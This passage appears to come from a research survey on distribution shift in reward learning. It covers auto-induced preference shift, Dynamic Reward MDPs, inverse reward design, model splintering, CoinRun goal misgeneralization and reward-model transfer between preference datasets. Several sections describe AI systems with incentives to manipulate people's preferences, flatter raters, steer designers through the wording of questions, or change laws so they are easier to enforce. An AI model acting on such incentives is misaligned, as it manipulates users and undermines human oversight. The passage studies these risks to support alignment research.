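In the cases so far, the system has not influenced people's judgments. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study what happens when it does in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data that an algorithm causes through its own behaviour.

They simulated a news site with several types of user. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. The visit then has two effects:

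- The loyalty of that type of user goes up or down, depending on how much the top article interests them. This changes who visits the site, $P(x)$, so it is covariate shift.
- That type of user becomes more interested in the topic of the top article. This changes what the same user clicks on, $P(y \mid x)$, so it is concept shift.

Each effect has its own rate, $\alpha_1$ for loyalty and $\alpha_2$ for interests, so researchers can speed up one without the other. They can also measure the loyalty effect by comparing the current mix of users with the original mix, and the interest effect by comparing each type's current interests with its original ones.

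Krueger and colleagues trained a network whose only task was to predict clicks. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs many copies of a network and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. They used 20 copies and replaced the worst every ten steps. A copy can do well by predicting its users better or by having made them easier to predict, and the selection process rewards both.

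Accuracy rose sooner with population-based training than with ordinary training, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. Above 60% accuracy, networks from population-based training had caused more of both shifts than equally accurate networks from ordinary training, though below 60% they had caused less.

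The experiment shows that two training methods with the same objective can change people to different extents. It is not evidence that real news sites change their readers, because Krueger and colleagues built both effects into the simulation. They found the same pattern only when the site began with a roughly even mix of users and when loyalty changed faster than interests.

Changes in people's judgments make it harder to check a reward model against new labels. If the model agrees with people's labels more each month, it may have improved, or people may have come to want what it rewards. Asking the same questions of people who have not used the system would help distinguish these explanations.

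### Dynamic Reward MDPs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to people who change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations:

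$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

The sets $S$, $\Theta$ and $A$ contain the possible states, cognitive states and actions. The transition rule $T$ gives the probability that action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$ and a new cognitive state $\theta'$. An action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. The same step can have a high reward under one $\theta$ and a low one under another.

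Adding $\theta$ to the reward model's inputs would turn this concept shift into covariate shift, as adding the clock did for the vacuum robot. Carroll and colleagues point out that this would not settle which value of $\theta$ should be used to evaluate outcomes. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now values this at −100, but the first exposure would make him a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, converting him is worthwhile from the third step onwards.

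Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing people so that they are easier to please can pay off |
| The person at the end | The same, and their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person they would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping someone improve on that |
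| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every possible version, none of whom may prefer that the system had done nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A system that maximises a person's starting preferences can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximises his original reward encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, which turns him into someone who is unhappy with the result.

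Fitting a reward model once and then training against it resembles this objective. Refitting it later may not help, because a person the system has already changed may ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to using the person's final evaluation, since people judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or has weaknesses that are hard to notice can then get a higher rating by changing how they judge it. The examples are small and invented, so they show that these problems can occur but not how often.

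### A simulation of strong alignment to old values

Tomašev and colleagues simulated what happens when everybody has an assistant that pulls them towards their own past values. The simulation had 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with no real people. In its simplest form, which leaves out social influence and random exploration, the model is

$$\dot V = \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

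where a dot means the rate of change. $V$ is the user's values, $M$ is the assistant's record of them, and $E$ is the set of values that best suits current social conditions. Users adapt to $E$ at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its record at rate $\lambda$. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it acts as a measure of influence, because it sets how hard the assistant pulls the user back towards its record.

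If $E$ moves at a constant velocity $v$, the user's values eventually trail it by a fixed distance:

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\,w}\;v$$

With the default values of $w$ = 0.05 and $\lambda$ = 0.1, a user whose assistant has no influence is 20 steps behind. The lag grows to 40 steps at an alignment strength of 0.1 and to 120 at 0.5. If the assistant updated its record five times as fast, the lag at 0.5 would fall to 40 steps.

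The assistant's record is always $v/\lambda$, or 10 steps, behind the user, however strong the pull. A user who is 120 steps out of date therefore finds that the assistant matches their values as well as ever, so they have no reason to use it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

The paper also tests a sudden change in $E$. Recovery took longer with stronger alignment, and in one 150-step run with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the population stayed far from the new values while continuing to rely on its assistants. The paper describes this state as persistent, but in the simplified equations the gap eventually closes if $E$ stays constant after the change. At the default settings, the gap in the long run halves about every 32 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and every 89 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.5, so 150 steps are too few to show whether the gap is permanent or closing slowly.

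The harm from strong alignment follows largely from the model's assumption that $E$ is the right place to be, so anything that slows people's movement toward it counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that older values can protect people when norms change for the worse, such as when human rights protections erode.

As a remedy, they propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user's values are far from $E$. The program in the simulation has access to the exact $E$, but a real assistant would have to estimate it, and its designer would first have to decide whether the new norms should be the target.

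## Situations on which the designer's labels are silent

In the kidney study, people could say which patient they preferred, though some gave a different answer two days later. New conditions can also include something that nobody asked the designer about, and sometimes the designer would not know how to answer.

### A reward written without lava in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer building a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she trains a classifier to recognise them and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava. The classifier has no category for lava and its output is meaningless, so the reward for driving on it is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

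When the engineer wrote the reward, she would already have said, if asked, that the robot should stay out of lava. Her wishes have not changed, so the lava is a case of model error at an input where the training and deployment distributions do not overlap.

Lava is a harder case than the heated room at 26 degrees, where the October labels at least showed a trend to extend. No square in the engineer's training environment contains lava, so there is no trend. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls this task "hyperpolation", which means estimating a function outside the subspace that contains the existing data.

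### Inferring the intended reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standard, in the environment they have in mind. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights in the written reward, such as the points per square of grass, and $w^*$ is the list the engineer intended. The term $\tilde\phi$ summarizes how the robot would behave in the training environment under the written reward, for example by the number of squares of each terrain it would cross. The constant $\beta$ sets how good the engineer is assumed to be at writing rewards.

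Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that a candidate $w$ is the intended reward:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, the candidate's probability before anyone sees the written reward. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the engineer might have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just because it gives all behaviour a high score.

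On an invented map, the written reward is −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. One route to the target crosses four squares of dirt and the other crosses two squares of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route, which scores −4 instead of −6. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and half the rewards the engineer might have written lead the robot to take the dirt route and half the grass route.

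One candidate swaps the two weights, giving −3 to dirt and −1 to grass. If the designer intended these weights, she would write a reward that leads to the dirt route only about once in 22,000 times, so we can practically rule this candidate out.

Three more candidates agree with the written reward about dirt and grass but value a square of lava at −10, 0 and +10. Under each of them, the engineer would write a reward that leads to the dirt route 88% of the time, because neither route crosses any lava and the lava weight is multiplied by zero. The three candidates therefore keep the same relative probabilities they had in the prior, and the lava weight in the written reward provides no information about what she wants there.

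The prior therefore matters a great deal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about inferring rewards from behaviour, where a reward of zero for everything can also fit the data.

The exact calculation is slow because $Z(w)$ requires solving a planning problem for every reward the engineer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. One uses only a limited sample of those rewards. The other applies inverse reinforcement learning as if the engineer had demonstrated the behaviour in $\tilde\phi$, with a higher $\beta$ corresponding to more imagined demonstrations.

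### Planning for the worst candidate

On a new map, the direct route crosses two squares of dirt and one of unfamiliar terrain. The way round crosses six squares of dirt. If the three candidates are equally likely, the total rewards are:

| Value of the unfamiliar square | Direct route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidates takes the direct route, because the average gives lava a weight of zero. The robot behaves as if it were sure that lava is harmless, so the inference has made no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. The worst case is −6 for the way round and −12 for the direct route, so the robot goes round.

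The worst case depends on where the zero point is, although the average did not. Suppose the designer measures each plan relative to the direct route. The direct route then always scores 0, while the way round scores 6, −4 or −14. Because the way round has the lower worst case, a cautious robot that compares plans by their worst cases takes the direct route and drives into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and compared three reference points: the starting state, the average behaviour in the training environment, and the other runs available on the map. The average training behaviour worked best, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it once for a whole run. The robot plans with a limited sample of candidate reward functions, and a single candidate may not assign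 a low reward to every kind of terrain.

### The 2017 experiments and later work

The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. Training maps had no lava, while test maps were 5% lava. The researchers compared robots that inferred the intended reward with one that took the written reward literally, and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the two simplest versions, the robot's sensors identified the terrain. The first version included a lava indicator that the engineer had never needed. The second had two sets of sensors that agreed on all the training terrain, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The inferring robots avoided the lava more often in the first version. In the second, they could not determine which set of sensors the engineer meant to reward, so planning for the worst case favoured targets on which both sets agreed.

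Two harder versions described each square by 50 numbers, none of which indicated lava directly. In one, the researchers fitted the reward to 1,000 labelled samples of grass, dirt and target, and the method worked about as well as with the simple sensors. In the other, the reward depended on a classifier's output, and every method did much worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square on a map for the target.

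The researchers supplied the written rewards, so the experiments do not test how real designers make mistakes. The rewards were also linear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as colour values, because no linear function of those values would come close to the intended reward. If the model family is misspecified in this way, none of the candidate rewards is right, and keeping all of them helps little.

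Later work also plans cautiously across candidates. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends the method and describes the cautious policy as preferring actions whose rewards vary little between candidates. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) selects candidates by their correlation with the written reward on a reference policy's behaviour, and uses importance weighting in its derivation.

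### Features that come apart

Lava was entirely new, but familiar things can also appear in new combinations. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who founded the company Aligned AI, call it "model splintering" when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world stop being valid in another, and "value splintering" when a reward function, goal or preference becomes invalid as a result.

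*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. The definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and restart it, so a police robot trained on the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons.

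*Reward splintering for AI design* gives a longer example. An AI system talks to people one at a time, and after each conversation the person clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". The designer gives a high reward for the first option and a low one for the second.

The system then starts to track whether people were in a good mood when they arrived. This helps it predict the clicks, but the clicks still determine the reward. Next it starts to track smiles, and finds that in the labelled conversations people almost always smiled if they clicked "happy" and almost never smiled otherwise. The reward could now depend on the click, the smile or some mixture. The choice between these makes no practical difference so far, because whatever increases one also increases the other.

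Then the system meets people who smile and leave without filling in the form, and bored people who click at random.

| | Smiles | Doesn't smile |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "happy" | High reward | No label |
| Doesn't click "happy" | No label | Low reward |

The designer's labels cover only cases where clicks and smiles agree. A reward based on clicks and a reward based on smiles fit those labels about equally well, but they differ in all other cases.

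The system can also break a correlation itself. In another example from the same post, the designer rewards a system for enforcing the law. The law was fixed during training, but a powerful enough system could change it, and the labels don't indicate whether enforcing a new law that is easier to enforce would count as success.

A reader of Armstrong and Gorman's post asked how splintering differs from underspecification, the established term for cases where many models fit the same data equally well. The click example is underspecified. The splintering account mainly adds a description of how the ambiguity comes to matter when the system's model of the world or its power changes.

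### Changed values and unsettled values

Most designers could settle the click example at once. They care how people feel, so they would value a real smile more than a random click. Like the engineer in the lava example, they have a preference that nobody recorded.

*Reward splintering for AI design* also raises questions that people may never have considered. Can someone with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, be truly happy? Is a simple program happy if it prints "I am happy" forever? The post tentatively answers yes for the person and no for the program, but calls both a matter of judgement. The answers matter because a system that maximises happiness would be free to sacrifice the interests of anyone who falls outside its definition of happiness.

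The vacuum robot's owner had a definite night target that a label could have revealed, but someone who has never thought about amnesia and happiness may not have a target. If the designer's view of an input $x$ is unsettled, neither $r^*_{\text{old}}(x)$ nor $r^*_{\text{new}}(x)$ has a definite value, so a reward model's score for $x$ cannot yet be right or wrong.

A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask the same question in several ways. A person with a settled view should give the same answer each time, apart from occasional mistakes. If the answer depends on the wording, the question may be creating the preference it was supposed to measure.

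### Generating several extrapolations

Armstrong and Gorman call their remedy concept extrapolation, or value extrapolation when the concept is a value or a reward. The system generates several reward functions that fit the labels, then chooses among them or combines them.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong says that getting the right rule among the candidates may be harder than choosing it from them. In his example, each image shows one digit above another, and the labelled images show either two zeros or two ones. A classifier could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or a single curve in either, so there are hundreds of possible rules. If many of the unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. Unlabelled data can therefore help identify which candidates to consider, but not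 which digit the designer meant.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, tried this on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days. An ordinary classifier learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm generated a second rule and displayed the images on which the two rules disagreed most. These images made it easy to see that the second rule detected tanks. A reader replied that it was hard to know what to take from the post without technical details.

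### The CoinRun test

Aligned AI later published results for CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that programs trained this way go to the right and tend to ignore a coin placed elsewhere.

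Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard program on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. Their own program, ACE, also explored 50 of the new levels without rewards and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the one with the coin. ACE then trained on the chosen reward function for another 100,000 steps.

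| Program | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement. They are comparing how far each program beat the one that always moves right, which was 16.2 percentage points for ACE and 3.6 for standard training. ACE got the coin in about 13 percentage points more levels than the standard program. The paper's abstract also says that ACE used no new reward information in the new environment, but that is true only of the prudent version, since the best result depended on a person's choice.

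ACE seemed to learn a different goal from the standard program. In one level it jumped back for a coin it had passed, while the standard program kept jumping against the right-hand wall. But ACE also trained on levels with the coin in random places and the standard program did not, so some of the gain may come from that training. The paper also doesn't report how well a program trained on the true reward in these levels would do, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 28% was achievable.

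Outsiders could not easily check the method, because it is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm finds its candidates. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported the result with the condition that it "holds up in real-world testing". He also noted that the company had a patent pending and had recently raised money at a $24 million valuation. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one environment.

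More varied training can solve the same problem without a special algorithm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, the program coped with coins elsewhere too. This works only if the designer realises in advance that the coin's position might vary.

The researchers always knew that the coin was the goal, so CoinRun tests whether a program can find a view that the designer already holds but the labels leave ambiguous. It provides no evidence about questions on which the designer has no view.

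### What caution costs

In the lava example, the cautious robot's detour leaves it 6 points better off if the unfamiliar square is worth −10, 4 points worse off if the square is harmless, and 14 points worse off if it is worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

If the square can only be lava or harmless, the detour is worthwhile on average when the chance of lava is above 40%. Most unfamiliar things are much less likely to be dangerous than that. A robot that treated every new colour of paint as possible lava would get little done, and it would take the detour on every trip, because avoiding the square provides no information about it. A worse outcome lowers the threshold. If lava destroys a robot worth 1,000 points, a 0.4% chance of lava justifies the detour.

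Caution also requires a plan that is acceptable under every candidate extrapolation, and Filan objects that there may not be one. He uses his bank balance as an example. He might always want it high, or he might want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Both extrapolations fit everything he has done so far, but once the blockchain reaches that length, anything good under one is bad under the other.

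Armstrong replies that cautious combination is a placeholder for a fuller method, and that a system should ignore sudden reversals unless a person's behaviour or other preferences suggest one. This seems reasonable for bank balances. But it leaves most of the difficulty in choosing which candidate reward functions to consider, because a worst-case planner does nothing if it considers too many and may overlook the lava if it considers too few.

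### What asking requires

The robot could avoid needless detours by asking the engineer what the unfamiliar square is worth. If the engineer can answer, the robot takes the direct route when the square is worth 0 or +10 and goes round when it is worth −10. The average reward is then (−6 − 2 + 8)/3, or 0, compared with −2 for always taking the direct route and −6 for always going round.

*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests a similar comparison for detecting splintering. If $p_i$ is the weight of candidate $R_i$, and $J_i(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns under it, the comparison can be written as

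$$\sum_i p_i \max_\pi J_i(\pi) \;-\; \max_\pi \sum_i p_i J_i(\pi)$$

The first term allows a different policy for each candidate, while the second requires one policy for the whole mixture. The difference is 2 for the lava example and zero whenever one policy is best for every candidate. A system could query the engineer only when the difference exceeds a threshold, so it would not send queries about paint.

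But the system must notice the difference before it acts. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a program playing the game CoinRun ask a supervisor for help. Its performance consistently improved when it could ask, but methods that relied on the program's internal state requested help only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin at all. During training the program could succeed without tracking the coin, so a coin in a new place did not prompt it to ask.

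Even when a question is well timed, the designer may not yet have an answer. Someone who already knows the goal can quickly choose between two CoinRun images, but deciding whether a person with amnesia can be happy requires forming a view, which takes time and some idea of what else would follow from it. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests starting from why happiness matters, then checking possible answers against broader commitments such as consistency and respect for individuals. If several answers pass these checks, the post recommends a cautious mixture of them.

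A designer whose views are unsettled is also easier to influence. If different wordings of a question would lead to different reward functions, a system that can predict the answers can choose its reward function by choosing the wording. The post proposes that people label examples of manipulative and honest questions for the system to learn from, but notes that a sufficiently capable system could also predict and steer those labels, leaving people with nothing to teach it. In the interview, Armstrong calls asking people a stopgap for current systems.

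A designer needs to be able to answer "I don't know yet", and the system needs something acceptable to do in the meantime. A robot can wait at the edge of lava while the engineer thinks. Franklin and colleagues observe that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts when new situations arise, which can take years. But a hospital could not suspend heart surgery while people reconsidered the definition of death, because patients would die.

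## Reward models moved to another preference dataset

The earlier examples mostly involved one shift at a time. When the vacuum robot moved to a dirtier flat, only the frequency of each speed changed, and when it then ran at night, only the owner's wishes changed. When developers reuse a reward model, both shifts usually happen together. For example, a reward model fitted to experts' ratings of long programming answers may later score short replies to customers, so the answers and the people judging them both differ. If it then picks the wrong answer more often, the developer has to find out whether it handles short replies badly or reproduces preferences that the customers don't share. Broader data or reweighting might help with unfamiliar replies, but different preferences require labels from the customers.

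### Training on one dataset and testing on another

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when reward models are moved from one public preference dataset to another. The study used weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a small model's labels. The small model represents people supervising a system more capable than they are.

Three of the datasets are about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three are about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, the researchers trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of the training pairs with their original labels. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the other half, using only labels from the teacher. One set of experiments used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the other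 used Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion. The researchers tested each student on unseen pairs from its own dataset and from the other two datasets in the same category.

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score, so random guessing gets 50%. Le and colleagues also report how much the student outperforms its teacher on the student's own dataset and on each of the others. The "net transfer score" is the gain on another dataset minus any loss on the student's own.

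They compared four ways of training the student. Plain training copies the teacher's labels. A second method adds a term that encourages confident predictions, so the student copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In SEAM, the large model writes reasons for and against each answer based on general principles, and the small model then chooses the label. The fourth method, ANCHOR, is their own. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on HelpSteer3, including a large model that learned from the original labels instead of a teacher's.

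| Model or method | Llama: HelpSteer3 | Llama: Anthropic Helpful | Llama: UltraFeedback | Qwen: HelpSteer3 | Qwen: Anthropic Helpful | Qwen: UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 67.4 |
| Plain | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Confidence term | 71.9 | 61.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| SEAM | 58.4 | 62.9 | 70.1 | 64.2 | 67.6 | 73.2 |
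| ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 56.8 | 72.1 |
| Original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 79.2 | 58.4 | 71.9 |

The plainly trained Llama student did well on HelpSteer3 but was little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Even the Qwen model with the original labels scored only 58.4% there. The preferred answer in that dataset is the longer one 59% of the time, so always picking the longer answer would do about as well.

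With both Llama and Qwen, SEAM was the worst method on HelpSteer3 and the best on Anthropic Helpful. This may be because the two datasets reward different things, so a model that learns HelpSteer3's preferences thoroughly does worse on Anthropic Helpful. It may also be that fitting HelpSteer3's long answers closely makes a model worse at judging short ones.

Moving a reward model to another dataset can also raise its accuracy. A Llama model trained on RAIL's original labels scored 91.1% on RAIL but 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels scored 89.3%. Such high agreement leaves little room for the two datasets' preferences to conflict on PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 81.2% on RAIL, about ten points below the RAIL-trained model.

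### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the student's internal activations towards features peculiar to that dataset. ANCHOR, short for representation anchoring, penalises this movement:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mismatch with the teacher's labels} + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{mean}\big[(H - H_{\text{ref}})^2\big]$$

$H$ contains the student's last-layer activations for the tokens of an answer, $H_{\text{ref}}$ contains the corresponding activations from a frozen copy of the model made before training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The full loss adds the penalties for both answers in a pair. Of the three strengths the researchers tried, the weakest, 0.0001, worked best. Stronger penalties kept the activations closer to the original but made it harder for the student to learn the labels.

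ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but these comparisons overlap. Of the 60, 24 use the gain over the teacher on another dataset and 24 use the net transfer score. These two measures are identical for ANCHOR because its students never did worse than their teachers on their own dataset.

ANCHOR's students beat their teachers in 23 of the 24 transfers. The exception was Qwen moving from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where the student scored 2.6 points below its teacher. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not solve this. Better labels for HelpSteer3 would not solve it either, since the large model with the original labels also scored below the teacher. On the same transfer, the Llama student beat its teacher by 8.2 points but reached only 61.2% accuracy.

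On average, ANCHOR's students were 5.45 points less accurate on another dataset than large models trained on that dataset's own labels. Large models trained on the first dataset's original labels were 5.22 points behind, so the teachers' mistakes account for only 0.23 points. Nearly all of the rest comes from moving between datasets. ANCHOR may improve how a student extends the old labels to new pairs, but it gives the student no new information about what the other dataset's annotators wanted.

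### One drop in accuracy, several causes

The datasets differ in nearly every respect. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred answers average 389 and 56 tokens respectively. Anthropic's labels record people's choices between two answers, HelpSteer3's are graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings on several dimensions. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels favour the safer answer, while RAIL's combine several criteria for responsible AI. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences.

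Some labels are also harder to predict than others. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels dropped from 79.3% to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, or 18.4 points before rounding. But a model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels reached only 72.6% there, so about 6.7 points of the drop reflect how difficult those labels are. The other 11.7 points could come from unfamiliar pairs, different preferences or both. Anthropic Helpful's labels may be harder to predict partly because Le and colleagues discarded pairs with equal scores, which removes close calls from datasets with graded scores but not from those where people had to choose one answer.

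Suppose the reward model picks the answer that HelpSteer3's annotators would have picked on a share $a$ of Anthropic's pairs, and the two groups of annotators would agree on a share $c$ of them. If the reward model's mistakes are independent of the annotators' disagreements, its measured accuracy is

$$ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

The second product is needed because a reward model that gets the old preference wrong gives the right answer whenever the new annotators disagree with the old ones. We would see an accuracy of 61% if the annotators always agreed and the reward model matched the old preferences 61% of the time, if the reward model always matched the old preferences and the annotators agreed 61% of the time, or if both rates were about 73%.

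A student can do worse than its teacher even when the right answers stay the same. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), teachers trained on ordinary photographs labelled distorted ones for students to learn from. With 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student was less accurate than its teacher, although distorting a photograph doesn't change its correct label. Qwen's failure on Anthropic Helpful is therefore not in itself evidence of a conflict between the annotators.

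An earlier set of tests for reward models tried to keep the target fixed. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of datasets, trained on one member of each pair and tested on the other. The preferred answer was always the one that followed the instruction better, and most datasets paired a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. The exception was a dataset about which Reddit comments got more upvotes, where agreement was 61%. Failures in these tests are therefore mostly model errors.

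Reward models often still worked when the subject changed a lot. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers about Python programming was right on 84% of questions about American history. But reward models often failed when a prompt offered $100 or a free personal trainer for a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models tended to prefer text to which a language model assigns high probability, which partly explains both results. This preference happens to favor the right answers about history, so success on an unfamiliar subject doesn't prove that the reward model learned the intended rule. The 15 hardest dataset pairs became the GENIES benchmark, and on six of them even the better training methods stayed close to chance or below it. These results are for 2023 models, but the design is still useful because it leaves little doubt about which answers are right.

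### Decomposing a drop on shared inputs

If labels exist in both conditions, a developer can compare old and new labels on inputs that occur in both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use this idea to divide up a loss in performance. Let $R_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the model's expected error on input $x$ under the old labels and $R_{\text{new}}(x)$ its expected error under the new ones. Let $S$ be a "shared" distribution that gives the most weight to inputs common in both conditions. Then

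$$E_{\text{new}}[R_{\text{new}}] - E_{\text{old}}[R_{\text{old}}] = \big(E_S[R_{\text{old}}] - E_{\text{old}}[R_{\text{old}}]\big) + E_S[R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}] + \big(E_{\text{new}}[R_{\text{new}}] - E_S[R_{\text{new}}]\big)$$

The middle term measures the effect of concept shift by keeping the inputs fixed and changing the labels. The outer terms change the inputs. The left term is large if the new conditions contain more of the familiar inputs on which the model already did badly, and the right term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

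Nobody can collect data from $S$ directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the data they have. They train a classifier to predict whether an input comes from the old or the new conditions. With equal amounts of data from each, every old example is weighted by the estimated probability that it is new, and every new example by the estimated probability that it is old. An input gets almost no weight if the classifier can identify with certainty which conditions it came from. The method needs labels from the new conditions, but fewer than training a new model would.

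One test of the method used American census data and random forests that predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia without information about education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the drop in accuracy to a changed relation between inputs and labels. The missing education data helped explain this change, since people in Maryland tend to have more education. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

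In another test, the training data covered only people aged 25 or under. The decomposition identified unfamiliar inputs as the problem, and labels from people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely contained too many young people, the decomposition identified the problem as familiar inputs in the wrong proportions, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Both diagnoses led to remedies that worked, although the researchers had created the problems and knew the causes.

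The vacuum robot example shows a limit of the method, which can attribute error from concept shift to a change in inputs. The table of daytime rewards had no error in either flat by day, so the whole error of 18.45 at night comes from concept shift. In the shared distribution, about 21% of inputs are at speed 0, 58% at speed 1 and 21% at speed 2. On this distribution, the change of labels adds 0.58 × 16 + 0.21 × 25, or about 14.5. The decomposition attributes the remaining 3.9 to a change in inputs, because the table's night-time error is largest at speed 2 and the dirtier flat has more of speed 2 than the shared distribution does. A different shared distribution would divide the error slightly differently, although Cai and colleagues found that their broad conclusions did not depend much on this choice.

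This decomposition would be difficult to apply to HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. A classifier could tell which dataset most pairs came from by length alone, so few pairs would get much weight. A developer could decompose the loss by a coarser description, such as the topic of the prompt. But then the middle term would include every difference between pairs on the same topic, so a difference in answer length would be counted as a change in preferences.

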